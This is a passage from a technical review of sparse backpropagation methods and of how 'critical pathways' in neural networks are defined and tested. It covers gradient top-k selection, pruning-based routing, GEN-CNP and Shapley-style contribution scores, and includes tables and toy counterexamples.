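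The tests covered tagging words with their part of speech, parsing the grammar of sentences and recognising handwritten digits. Each hidden layer had 500 units. The last column of the table shows results for a control network, which had only $k$ units per hidden layer and was trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | Entries kept | Accuracy, full gradient | Accuracy, top $k$ | Accuracy, small network |
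|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 5 of 500 (1%) | 97.07% | 97.12% | 96.40% |
| Parsing | 20 of 500 (4%) | 89.84% | 90.01% | 88.37% |
| Digits | 20 of 500 (4%) | 97.82% | 98.01% | 95.77% |

Sun and colleagues concluded that discarding most of the gradient improves accuracy, probably because it leaves weakly relevant weights alone and so reduces overfitting. The evidence for an improvement is thin, and the safer conclusion is that accuracy did not suffer. The gains in the table are at most 0.19 percentage points, and on the development data, which were used to decide when to stop training, the same three networks scored 0.04 to 0.10 points lower than with full training. With another optimiser, the test gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.48 points.

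In one control, keeping $k$ random entries worked less well than keeping the $k$ largest, so an entry's size matters. In another, the small networks did clearly worse, so the full networks needed their 500 units even though each example updated only 5 or 20 of them per layer.

None of this measures $C_{90}$, because training can succeed with a crude gradient as long as the updates point in roughly the right direction over many examples. The top 4% of entries might hold 90% of the total or much less.

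### What happens to the discarded entries

Discarding the smallest entries introduces a bias. If two units have gradients of 3 and 2 on every example and $k$ is 1, the second never receives an update. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Memorized Sparse Backpropagation*, raised this objection and proposed to carry the discarded part over to the next training step. With $\partial \ell / \partial z$ for the loss gradient at the layer's totals, $g$ for the shortened gradient and $m$ for the memory, which starts at zero, each step computes

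$$g = \mathrm{top}_k\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} + m\Big), \qquad m \leftarrow \gamma\Big(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} + m - g\Big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.8, the first step uses the 3 and stores 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the second unit. At the next step that unit has 2 + 1.6 = 3.6, and its turn comes.

The discarded entries did contain something useful, since using the memory raised accuracy. With 4% of entries kept, the digit classifier reached 98.23% accuracy with the memory, against 97.84% without it and 97.86% with the full gradient. The difference was larger under extreme sparsity. In a digit classifier with 5,000 hidden units per layer, keeping 0.2% of entries lowered accuracy from 98.10% to 96.22%, and the memory raised it to 98.16%. At 0.1%, the memory recovered most of the loss, bringing accuracy to 97.71%.

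The memory is only an approximate remedy. A weight's gradient is the product of the entry at the unit and the activation that comes in through the weight. The memory stores only the entry, so an entry left over from one step is multiplied by the incoming activations of the next step.

Zhang and colleagues also connect the method to a general result that training converges on a well-behaved loss if the angle between the estimated and true gradients is small enough. For a single vector, the cosine of that angle is the square root of the kept entries' share of the sum of squares. If the top 4% of entries held 90% of that sum, the angle would be about 18 degrees. If all entries were equally large, it would be about 78 degrees. Zhang and colleagues prove that keeping enough entries makes the angle as small as desired, but they do not prove that 4% is enough.

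More recent methods remove the bias by sampling, though this makes the gradient noisier. They keep each entry with probability $q$ and divide the kept entries by $q$. For example, an entry of 2 that is kept a quarter of the time counts as 8 when it is kept, so its average is still 2.

Pankov and Harik (2025), in *SUS backprop*, applied this to attention, where each token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it. They made the chance of keeping a connection proportional to its attention weight, up to a maximum of 1. In a small OPT model reading 2,000 tokens, they cut about 99% of the gradient flow through attention while raising the gradient's variance by only about 1%. They did not test how well a model trained this way would perform. In most layers, an average of around 10% of the preceding tokens held 90% of the attention weight. A few attention heads spread their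 weight far more widely, but cutting the gradient through them did little harm. Attention weights belong to the forward pass, so their concentration alone doesn't show how concentrated the gradient is.

Deng, Fan and Li (2026) measured this directly in *LazyFlash*. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on long texts, divided each text into blocks of 128 tokens, and scored each block by the size of the loss gradient at its attention output. Their method skips low-scoring blocks as long as the skipped blocks together account for no more than a set share of the total squared gradient, normally 10%. Within that limit, it computed only 18% of the blocks for texts of 8,000 tokens and 10% for texts of 32,000. The gradient was therefore strongly concentrated in a small share of the text, though the study measured blocks of text and not hidden units. Some of that concentration arose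 because only the model's final answer counted towards the loss.

Deng and colleagues used the budget to set the number of blocks and then sampled which ones to keep. They compared this with other rules at a similar computing cost on a benchmark of long-text tasks:

| Blocks kept in the backward pass | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 29.64 |
| Sampled by gradient size, with a budget | 30.24 |
| Fixed share with the largest gradients, as in meProp | 28.45 |
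| Fixed share with the most attention | 27.07 |
| Random | 21.18 |
| No fine-tuning | 19.70 |

Bias may not explain all of the gap between the second and third rows, because the budget also adapts to each text and attention head, while the fixed share does not. When the budget rose from 10% to 30% of the squared total, the score fell to 22.32, most of the way back to that of the model without fine-tuning. A part of the gradient that makes up a minor share of the squared total can therefore still be necessary for training.

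Sampling also works in a language model's output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary. *Distillation with Errors* (2026) uses it there when training one model to imitate another. Each gradient estimate uses only a small sample of the vocabulary, but its expected value equals the full gradient.

### Contributions inside image classifiers

All these training methods use the loss gradient. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured how much hidden units contribute to an answer. Their method, CODEC, instead starts with integrated gradients for the score of the class that the network ranks highest. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they then add up the contributions from all image positions within each channel (the output of one filter) to get one number per channel for each image.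 They did this for 50,000 images from 1,000 classes.

To compare contributions with activations, they used the Hoyer index, which for $n$ values $c_1, \dots, c_n$ is

$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \sum_i |c_i| \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

The index is 0 when all values are equally large and 1 when only one is nonzero. The five contributions in the earlier example score 0.55. In every layer Melander and colleagues examined, contributions had a higher index than activations, and the index for contributions rose with depth. They conclude that only a small subset of channels matters for each decision.

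It is hard to judge how few activations carry most of the gradient. The paper plots the index for ResNet-50 but gives no values in the text. In the attention layers of the transformer ViT-B, the index is about 0.1 to 0.2 higher for the contributions than for the activations, and sometimes exceeds 0.5. These layers have 768 channels, so 206 equally large contributions and 562 zeros would produce an index of 0.5. That is 27% of the channels, which is clearly sparse but still more than a few. The concentration also depends on what counts as a unit. When the contributions were added up within each attention head, the heads were barely more specialised than random groups of channels.

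Cancellation may account for part of the difference in ResNet-50. If a channel contributes +3 at one place in the image and −2.9 at another, its contributions sum to 0.1, but its activations cannot cancel because they are never negative. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, though this link weakened with depth.

The second half of the method looks for groups of channels that contribute together. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few building blocks, describes each image's contributions as a weighted sum of recurring patterns, called modes. If $c$ is the list of channel contributions for one image,

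$$c \approx D z$$

where each column of $D$ is a mode with one weight per channel, and $z$ states how strongly each mode is present. Any entry of $z$ below a threshold becomes zero. With three times as many modes as channels, the reconstruction accounted for 85% of the variance on average. The analysis covers positive contributions only. In the five-unit example it would keep +5, +0.5 and +0.2, which sum to 5.7, and lose the −4 that brings the output down to 1.4.

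To test the modes, Melander and colleagues then took the one that best tracked each class, removed the channels with the largest weights in it, and compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on others. For "black widow", where they used the two best modes, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Overall, fewer channels had to be removed to disable a class when the modes were built from contributions than when they were built from activations.

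The interventions were less effective in ViT-B, where removing an entire feed-forward block lowers performance by only about 10%. In the model's token features, the vectors that pass from block to block, activation modes tracked the image classes better than contribution modes did. But removing an activation mode's channels in the deeper half of the network reduced performance more on other classes than on the class the mode tracked. Activation can therefore be a poor guide to causes, since some of the units most active for a class apparently made the network less likely to predict it.

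### From one input to a dataset

These interventions show that a group of channels matters for a class on average, and the Hoyer index describes one image at a time. Neither ranks units by their importance over a whole dataset. A ranking by average accuracy would give the black widow channels almost no importance, because black widows make up only 50 of the 50,000 images. A network that misclassified all of them but did as well as before on every other class would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy.

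The units with the largest loss gradients also change from example to example. In *Training Simplification and Model Simplification for Deep Learning*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2017) recorded how often each unit was among the $k$ with the largest gradients during training. Some units were never selected, but there were too few of them for their removal to shrink the network much, so the researchers also removed units that were rarely selected, such as those left out on 90% of examples.

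That rule deletes specialist units, and it would delete every unit in layer B from the previous section, where each unit serves one kind of input in twenty. In the trained networks, accuracy dropped after each round of removal and recovered with further training, and the final networks were often about a ninth of their original size. The recovery shows that a smaller network could learn the task, but the earlier drop means that some of the units that rarely made the top $k$ had still been contributing to accuracy.

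## Pathways defined as the smallest subnetwork that keeps the prediction

A unit that hardly matters across a dataset may still be essential for one input. To explain a single prediction, some researchers therefore prune the network for that input alone. They look for the smallest set of units that gives the same output and call it the critical pathway.

Let $a$ be the activations of all $N$ units on an input $x$, and let $m$ be a mask with a 1 for every unit that stays and a 0 for every unit that goes. Khakzar and colleagues write the pruning objective as

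$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output of the full network and $f(x;\, m \odot a)$ is the output after the mask zeroes the units that are not kept. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two outputs, $\|m\|_0$ counts the units kept, and $\kappa$ is the number allowed. The smallest pathway is the solution for the lowest $\kappa$ that preserves the output, or at least the predicted class. Zeroing a unit changes the inputs to later layers, so the units kept there may have different activations than in the full network.

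Nobody can try every mask. VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, has about 4,000 channels, which allow more than $10^{1200}$ masks.

### Learning a gate for every channel

Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, replaced the on/off mask with adjustable gates. Their method, Distillation Guided Routing, takes one image and a trained network whose weights stay fixed, and proceeds as follows:

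1. Run the full network and record the probability $p_i$ that it gives to each class $i$.
2. Attach a gate $\lambda_k$ to each channel $k$. The gate multiplies the channel's activations and starts at 1.
3. Run the gated network, record its probabilities $q_i$ and compute the loss below.
4. Adjust the gates by one step of gradient descent and raise any negative gate to zero. Repeat from step 3, for 30 steps in all.
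5. Among the steps at which the gated network still ranks the same class first, take the gates with the lowest loss.

$$-\sum_i p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|$$

The first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. It uses the network's own prediction rather than the correct label, so a misclassified image gets a route to the wrong answer. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pulls every positive gate towards zero with the same force. With the published settings ($\gamma$ = 0.05, a learning rate of 0.1 and momentum of 0.9), the penalty alone would bring a gate from 1 to 0 in 29 of the 30 steps. A channel therefore stays on the route only if the first term has kept its gate above zero.

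The channels with gates above zero form the route, and the gate values rank them. A gate can exceed 1, up to a limit of 10, to make up for signal that other channels no longer supply. The route is then a rescaled part of the network.

Wang and colleagues ran the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The table combines their VGG-16 results with results from their supplementary material for two other classifiers. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

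| Network | Channels kept, on average | Top-5 accuracy, full network | Top-5 accuracy, route only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 22.4% | 78.7% | 77.2% |
| VGG-16 | 13.5% | 90.0% | 88.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 12.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |

In VGG-16, the method removes about 87% of the channels without changing the network's top prediction. Top-1 accuracy cannot change, because step 5 rejects any gates that alter the prediction.

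It is unclear how close 13.5% is to the smallest possible share. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which removed the channels with the weakest activations, 2% at a time, until the prediction changed. This search kept 89% of the channels. Both searches had to preserve the same prediction, but the gate-based search found routes less than a sixth as large, so a published size is only an upper limit on the smallest possible size. Part of the gap may arise because the gates can amplify channels.

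As a check, Wang and colleagues zeroed the route's channels in the full network. Removing the 1% of these channels with the largest gates (about five channels, or 0.13% of all channels) lowered top-1 accuracy by 34%. Removing the whole route brought accuracy close to zero. They did not compare this with removing the same number of randomly chosen active channels, so it is hard to say how much of the loss is specific to the route.

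### Routes within a class

If routes reflect what the network recognises, images of the same class should have similar routes. Wang and colleagues grouped images by their gate values in one layer at a time, without using the labels. The groups matched the true classes better in higher layers than in lower ones.

Routes also varied within a class in ways that made sense. Grouping images of tench, a freshwater fish, by their routes put side views of the fish in one group, anglers holding it in another, and unusual pictures, including one rotated by 90 degrees, in a third. For 100 classes, crowd workers judged whether grouping by routes or by the activations of a late layer put similar-looking images together. They preferred routes in 52% of cases and activations in 22%, and saw no difference in the rest.

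In *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) built a separate network for each class from a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For every filter in the last six convolutional layers, they multiplied its average activation on a class by the size of the gradient of that class's score. In each of these layers, they kept the 52 of 512 filters with the highest products. They left the earlier layers whole, set the ten output biases to zero and did not retrain the networks. The reduced networks accepted 98.6% of the images of their own class on average and wrongly accepted 11.0% of the others.

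With ten equally common classes, there are nine times as many images to reject as to accept, so the second figure means that about half of the images such a network accepts belong to another class. The network can still recognise its class with the remaining filters, but it no longer reliably distinguishes that class from the others.

Yu and colleagues averaged over each class before choosing the filters and did not compare the pathways of individual images, although Khakzar and colleagues cite their work for the finding that the pathways of active units overlap strongly within a class. The evidence that individual inputs of one class have similar routes comes from Wang and colleagues, and it is strongest for the higher layers.

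### From the same output to the same computation

Treating such a pathway as an explanation assumes that if a subnetwork gives the same output as the full network, and no smaller subnetwork does, then the full network used that subnetwork to reach its output. Running the subnetwork shows whether the outputs match, and a better search can get closer to the smallest subnetwork that matches. But even if both conditions hold, the full network could have reached its output another way.

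A network with four units is enough to show this. The input is 1, both units in the first layer output 1, and the rest of the network is

$$b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2), \qquad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2a_2), \qquad y = b_1 + b_2$$

| Units kept | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

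In the full network, the pre-activation of $b_2$ is −1, so $b_2$ is inactive and the output comes from $a_2$ through $b_1$. Zeroing $a_2$ removes its contribution of −2 to $b_2$, so $b_2$ becomes active and outputs 1, and the network's output is again 1. No single unit gives $y$ = 1 on its own, so both pairs are smallest subnetworks, and the pruning objective does not distinguish the pair that the network used from the other.

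More data would not solve this problem. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ both equal the input whenever it is positive, the wrong pair gives the right output for every positive input, even though $b_2$ is always silent in the full network. A search that chose this pair would choose it for every positive input, so the pathways would overlap perfectly. Similar pathways within a class therefore do not prove that the network uses them.

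Excluding units that were silent in the full network would fix this example, but the inference would still fail if the second layer were $b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a_2)$ and $b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 0.9a_2)$. Then $b_1$ outputs 0.9 and $b_2$ outputs 0.1, so all four units are active and $y$ is still 1. Keeping only $a_2$ and $b_1$ gives $y = 0.9$, while keeping only $a_1$ and $b_2$ gives $y = 1$, because removing $a_2$ raises $b_2$ from 0.1 to 1. The smallest subnetwork with the same output is now unique and contains no silent unit, yet it runs through $b_2$, which supplied only a tenth of the full network's output.

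The same ambiguity occurs in networks that learned their weights. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to list every candidate circuit, meaning every part of the network that might reproduce its behaviour on the task. They found that several circuits could each reproduce the behaviour of the same network.

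In larger models the smallest circuit is sometimes unique. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small, an early language model, with five models that have the same architecture and differ from one another only in their random starting weights. All six completed sentences with the right person's name at least 98.9% of the time. In each of the five, exactly one pair of the 144 attention heads was sufficient by the paper's criterion, while GPT-2 small needed three heads. So models that behave alike can need circuits of different sizes. Even a unique smallest subnetwork would not justify the inference, since the second four-unit example also had one.

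### How often the pathway contains silent units

Khakzar and colleagues tested whether pruning makes this mistake in VGG-16. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they extracted pathways that kept 10% of the units and counted how many of the kept units were inactive in the full network. They call a unit dead if it is inactive for the image being tested, even if other images activate it.

One method used a deliberately bad greedy algorithm. It scores every unit by the absolute value of gradient times activation, removes the lowest-scoring units, recomputes the scores and repeats. Silent units score zero and would normally be removed first, but an extra rule keeps them as long as they are silent. Removing active units switches on some of the silent ones, which can then produce the output instead. About 69% of the units in the final pathways were originally silent.

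The 69% figure may be no higher than chance, because a random tenth of the units would contain the same proportion of silent units as the whole network. It would be meaningful if the pathways preserved the network's output. Khakzar and colleagues state that the greedy pathways give the same response as the full network, but they don't report how often the prediction stayed the same.

Later results raise doubts about this. In *On Model Explanations with Transferable Neural Pathways*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran the greedy algorithm on two other classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-11. On ImageNet, the pathways it found classified only 8.4% and 3.8% of images correctly, respectively, while the full networks classified over 99.9% correctly. The full networks scored this high because Lin and colleagues trained and tested them on the same images, shrunk to 32 pixels. The greedy pathways in those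 networks mostly failed the pruning objective, so their silent units are weak evidence about pathways that meet it.

The figure for Distillation Guided Routing is lower, but it is better evidence because Wang and colleagues designed the method in good faith to keep the prediction. With all gates starting at 1, about 8% of the units in its pathways were originally silent on the image, and the rest were active. But an active unit can also take on a much larger role after pruning, as the modified four-unit network shows. The count does not include such cases, so it is a lower limit on how far the pathway departs from the original computation.

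### Where the gates start

Wang and colleagues set every gate to 1 at the start and did not discuss the choice. Khakzar and colleagues also tried random starting values between 0 and 1, and the resulting pathways differed much more from the set of originally active units.

The first four-unit network suggests why. Suppose the method adjusts the gates to bring $y$ close to 1, with a small penalty on their sum. If all the gates start at 1, $b_2$ is inactive, so $a_1$ and $b_2$ have no effect on the output. The penalty shrinks their gates to zero and leaves the pair the network actually used.

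Now suppose the gates on $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ start at 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The total inside $b_2$ is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the unit is already active when the search begins, and $y$ is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.46. The quickest way to raise $y$ is to open the gates on $a_1$ and $b_2$ further and close the one on $a_2$, so the search ends at the wrong pair. If the starting values are uniformly random, $b_2$ is active at the start in a quarter of cases.

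Lin and colleagues found a similar case with VGG-11 on ImageNet. When they kept only the pathway, accuracy was 99.95% if routing started from 1 and 99.94% if it started from random values. When they instead removed the pathway from the full network, accuracy fell to 0.4% or less at every pathway size they tried for pathways that started from 1, but stayed between 88% and 90% for those that started from random values. The randomly started pathways could therefore produce the predictions by themselves, but the network remained mostly accurate without them.

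Visualising the pathways supported the same conclusion. Khakzar and colleagues restricted VGG-16 to a pathway with 2% of its units, selected using a photograph of figs, and searched for an image that would maximise the response. The image resembled noise when the pathway came from greedy pruning or from gates that started at random values. It showed features of the original photograph when the gates started at 1 or when they chose units by their contribution to the output, the rule they propose instead of pruning.

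For a photograph of a bird, Khakzar and colleagues visualised the top unit of each pathway in the last convolutional layer. Routing from 1 selected a unit that responds to feathers, and the contribution methods selected one for the bird's eye. The top units of the other pruning pathways were unrelated to the image. These are individual examples and judging them is subjective, but they agree with the counts of silent units. They conclude that routing from 1 still roughly contains the critical units, which explains why Wang and colleagues found meaningful routes.

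The search gives a better result when it starts from the full network (a start at 1) and stays close to it. Neither the definition nor the pruning objective gives a reason to search this way.

### A model that predicts the pathway

Lin and colleagues saw different problems with the earlier methods. Pathways for images of the same class varied too much to support general conclusions about the class, and every image got a pathway of the same size, regardless of how many units it needed. They proposed GEN-CNP, a second network that learns to predict a pathway from the first network's activations.

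For each layer of the classifier, a small convolutional block condenses the activations into a compact set of patterns. A shared network then scores the patterns from all layers together, which lets information about the class in deep layers influence the choice of units in early ones. Further blocks expand the scores to the original size of each layer and round them to 0 or 1. Training covers the whole dataset and minimises

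$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\, m \odot a)\big) + \beta\, \|m\|_2^2$$

where $m$ is the predicted mask and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. Every entry of $m$ is 0 or 1, so the squared norm is simply the number of units kept. This is the pruning objective again, with a price per unit in place of a fixed number. The difference is that one trained model produces all the masks, whereas routing solves each image separately.

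The predicted pathways kept the classifier's confidence better. On ImageNet, AlexNet lost 10 percentage points of confidence on average when reduced to the GEN-CNP pathway, and 52 points with routing from 1. They also overlapped more within a class, according to a score based on Jaccard similarity:

| Network and images | Routing from 1 | Routing from random values | GEN-CNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 15.6% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
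| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 21.7% | 19.1% | 40.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 19.4% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
| VGG-11, ImageNet | 27.4% | 7.3% | 58.0% |

The scores are more useful for comparing methods than as literal shares, because Lin and colleagues report 0.00% for random masks even though random sets of units overlap slightly, as in layer C earlier. GEN-CNP's lead is also unsurprising, since they designed it to bring class information into every layer.

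In the transfer test, Lin and colleagues collected the pathways of some images in a class, kept the units that occurred in most of them, and applied this class pathway to other images of the same class. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the class pathways classified 100% of images correctly, compared with 77.46% for the full network, even when they were built from only a tenth of the images. They suggest that the pathways leave out noisy units that cause errors in the full network.

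A simpler explanation for the perfect score is that choosing the pathway requires knowing the image's class, so a "dog" pathway that answers "dog" to everything would score 100% on dogs. The test would also need to apply that pathway to images of other classes, such as cats, as Yu and colleagues did when they measured wrong acceptances. A perfect score is also a poor sign in an explanation, because the full network gets 22.54% of the images wrong, and a pathway that gets them right has changed the predictions it was supposed to explain. Routing from random values scored 100% too, so the test does not separate good pathways from bad ones.

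The objection to pruning also applies to GEN-CNP, because its loss still rewards only producing the same output from few units. The predictor takes the activations as input and could learn to avoid silent units, but the loss penalises choosing a silent unit no more than choosing an active one. The best evidence for GEN-CNP is that removing its pathways from the full VGG-11 network left accuracy below 0.2%, which shows that they include units the network needs. But routing from 1 did almost as well on this test, and its pathways in VGG-16 still contained originally silent units. A direct check would count the originally silent units in each predicted pathway and compare the activations of the other units before and after pruning, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

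## Pathways defined by how much each unit contributes

Pruning can select units that the full network did not use, because its objective looks only at the output. Khakzar and colleagues therefore define the critical pathway differently. They run the full network on the input, score every unit by its contribution to the output, and keep the top share. If $c_j$ is the score of unit $j$ and $c_\kappa$ is the lowest score that still fits the permitted number of units, the pathway is

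$$\{\,j : c_j \ge c_\kappa\,\}$$

This requires no search, but the result depends entirely on how the score is computed.

### The Shapley value of a unit

Khakzar and colleagues start from the Shapley value. For a layer of $n$ units, let $v(C)$ be the output when only the units in the set $C$ keep their activations and the rest of the layer is zero. The value of unit $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \not\ni j} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C)\big)$$

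If the units join in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the units in $C$ come before $j$, so the Shapley value is the average rise in the output when $j$ joins.

The Shapley value is appealing because it is the only measure of a unit's contribution that meets four requirements, which *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) sets out for networks. The units' values must add up to the total. A unit that never changes the result must get zero, and two interchangeable units must get the same value. If the result is the sum of two measures, a unit's value must be the sum of its values for each measure.

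Computing these values exactly is infeasible, because each unit in a layer of 512 has $2^{511}$ possible sets of companions, which is more than $10^{153}$. Ghorbani and Zou instead estimated them for all 17,216 filters of the image classifier Inception-v3 together, by removing filters one at a time in random orders. They stopped each pass once the network was too damaged to work, and concentrated the sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Removing the ten highest-ranked filters lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it. These values measure contributions to accuracy over many images, so finding pathways for individual inputs would require a new round of sampling for each image.

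### Two cheaper scores

Khakzar and colleagues use two approximations. NeuronMCT (marginal contribution, Taylor) is the absolute value of gradient times activation, and takes a single forward and backward pass:

$$c_j = \left| a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

NeuronIntGrad applies integrated gradients to a hidden layer, with all activations at zero as the baseline:

$$c_j = a_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha a)}{\partial a_j}\, d\alpha$$

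Here $a$ is the vector of the layer's activations, and 50 steps approximate the integral. (The formula in the paper appears to scale only unit $j$. That would give the exact effect of zeroing the unit alone, and the scores would no longer add up to the layer's total, so the whole layer has to shrink together.)

The two four-unit networks from the pruning discussion show how the scores behave. In both, the input is 1, $a_1 = a_2 = 1$ and $y = b_1 + b_2 = 1$. The first has $b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2)$ and $b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2a_2)$, and the second has $b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9a_2)$ and $b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 0.9a_2)$.

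| Network and score | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First, Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Second, NeuronMCT and NeuronIntGrad | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second, Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first network, both approximations select $a_2$ and $b_1$, the pair that produced the output. The exact Shapley value gives half the credit to $a_1$, which feeds only the inactive unit $b_2$, because the average includes the case where $a_2$ is absent and $b_2$ becomes active. So the exact value, although it is the theoretical ideal, partly repeats the mistake of pruning. The approximations avoid it here because the same units stay active as the layer's activations shrink towards zero.

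The highest-scoring units need not form a path. In the second network, the two highest scores belong to $a_1$ and $b_1$, which are not connected. The unit $a_2$ is connected to $b_1$, but its score is zero because its effects through $b_1$ and $b_2$ cancel.

The approximations also treat negative contributions differently. If five units contribute +5, −4, +0.5, −0.3 and +0.2, as in an earlier example, NeuronMCT ranks the +5 and −4 units highest. NeuronIntGrad as defined keeps the sign, so it ranks the +5 and +0.5 units highest and leaves out the −4 unit, which lowers the output.

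### Silent units and comparisons between layers

Both approximations multiply by a unit's activation, so a silent unit scores zero. Khakzar and colleagues prove that its Shapley value with a zero baseline is also zero, because setting a unit to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, whichever other units in its layer are present. If the cut-off is above zero, the pathway therefore contains only active units. This follows from the definition, so the absence of silent units is not independent evidence that these pathways are better than pruned ones.

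The method ranks all units of the network in one list, which requires scores from different layers to be comparable. For NeuronIntGrad, the argument rests on completeness. The scores in each layer $i$ add up to

$$\sum_j c_j^i = f(x) - f(a^i \leftarrow 0)$$

where the last term is the output after zeroing the whole layer. Every layer therefore divides up a change in the same output. For NeuronMCT, Khakzar and colleagues argue that each score already stands for a change in the output.

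Completeness puts the scores on a common scale, but ranking units by score can still favour some layers over others. The output after zeroing a layer depends on the biases in later layers, so the scores can sum to different totals in different layers. The number of units in a layer also affects the ranking. In VGG-16, the first convolutional layer has about 3.2 million units, counting each image position separately, and the last has about 100,000. If the scores in these two layers had the same total, the average score would be 32 times larger in the last layer, and a single cut-off would favour late layers.

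The pathways from the two approximations differed mostly in the early layers of VGG-16 and overlapped more towards the end. This would be expected if the approximations diverge more when there are more ReLUs between a unit and the output.

### The pathway gradient

To find out which parts of an image a pathway responds to, Khakzar and colleagues hold every unit outside the pathway constant at its current activation. Those units pass on no gradient, so the gradient of the output with respect to the input runs only through the pathway. The researchers use this "pathway gradient" as a map of important pixels. It is the sum over the active paths that stay inside the pathway.

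In the three-unit network at (1, 0.5), suppose the pathway consists of $h_1$ alone. The frozen $h_3$ supplies a constant 0.1, so the output is still 4.6, but the gradient changes from (6.2, −2.8) to (6, −3).

Freezing changes the network much less than the zeroing used in pruning. Every unit receives the same input as before, so no inactive unit can become active. But the frozen network gives the same output as the full network for any pathway, even an empty one, so their agreement is no evidence that the pathway is sufficient.

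### What the local linearity result covers

Khakzar and colleagues prove that the frozen network is locally linear, meaning that it computes a single linear function within some distance of the input. The proof uses a known formula for that distance:

$$r(x) = \min_j \frac{|z_j|}{\lVert \nabla_x z_j \rVert_2}$$

where $z_j$ is the total inside unit $j$ and the minimum covers all units whose total changes with the input. If every unit in the pathway is active, every $z_j$ is above zero, and so is the distance. A cut-off above zero guarantees this, because a unit with a non-zero score must have a non-zero activation.

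The result is correct, but it separates the frozen network from the original less than it seems to, because by the same formula the original is also locally linear wherever no unit's total is exactly zero. The three-unit network, for example, is linear within a distance of 0.35 of (1, 0.5). It is also linear around (0.51, 1), but only within 0.009, because that point is close to the line where $h_1$ switches off. A poster by Khakzar and colleagues nonetheless contrasts the two networks by stating that the original is not locally linear. The practical objection in the paper, that gradients can change drastically close to an input, is sounder.

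Freezing can enlarge the linear region. At (0.51, 1), $h_3$ contributes the most, and using it as the whole pathway increases the region from 0.009 to 0.36. The new gradient, (0.2, 0.2), is stable because it leaves out $h_1$, which is about to switch off but still supplies 37% of the output.

Freezing can also make the region smaller. In the second four-unit network, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ both equal the input $x$ whenever $x$ is positive. The full network computes $y = x$ for every positive $x$, so at $x = 1$ it is linear within a distance of 1. The top three units are $a_1$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. With $a_2$ frozen at 1, $b_2$ becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$ and switches off at 0.9, so the distance shrinks to 0.1. If the pathway keeps only the top two units, $a_1$ and $b_1$, its gradient is zero, as if the input had no effect.

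The theorem gives no lower limit on the size of the region, and Khakzar and colleagues report no measured sizes. Whether the frozen network is linear over a useful distance in a real classifier remains open.

### Tests of the pixel maps

Khakzar and colleagues tested the pathway gradient in three ways. The first test checks whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of ResNet-50 with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compared the maps before and after on 1,000 ImageNet images. The pathway maps changed clearly. Some established methods produce nearly the same map for a randomised network, so they reconstruct the image rather than explain the prediction. Passing this test is a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

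In the second test, they removed the pixels with the lowest scores first and measured how much the output changed. If the map is good, the output should hardly change. They ran the altered images through the original network, without freezing anything.

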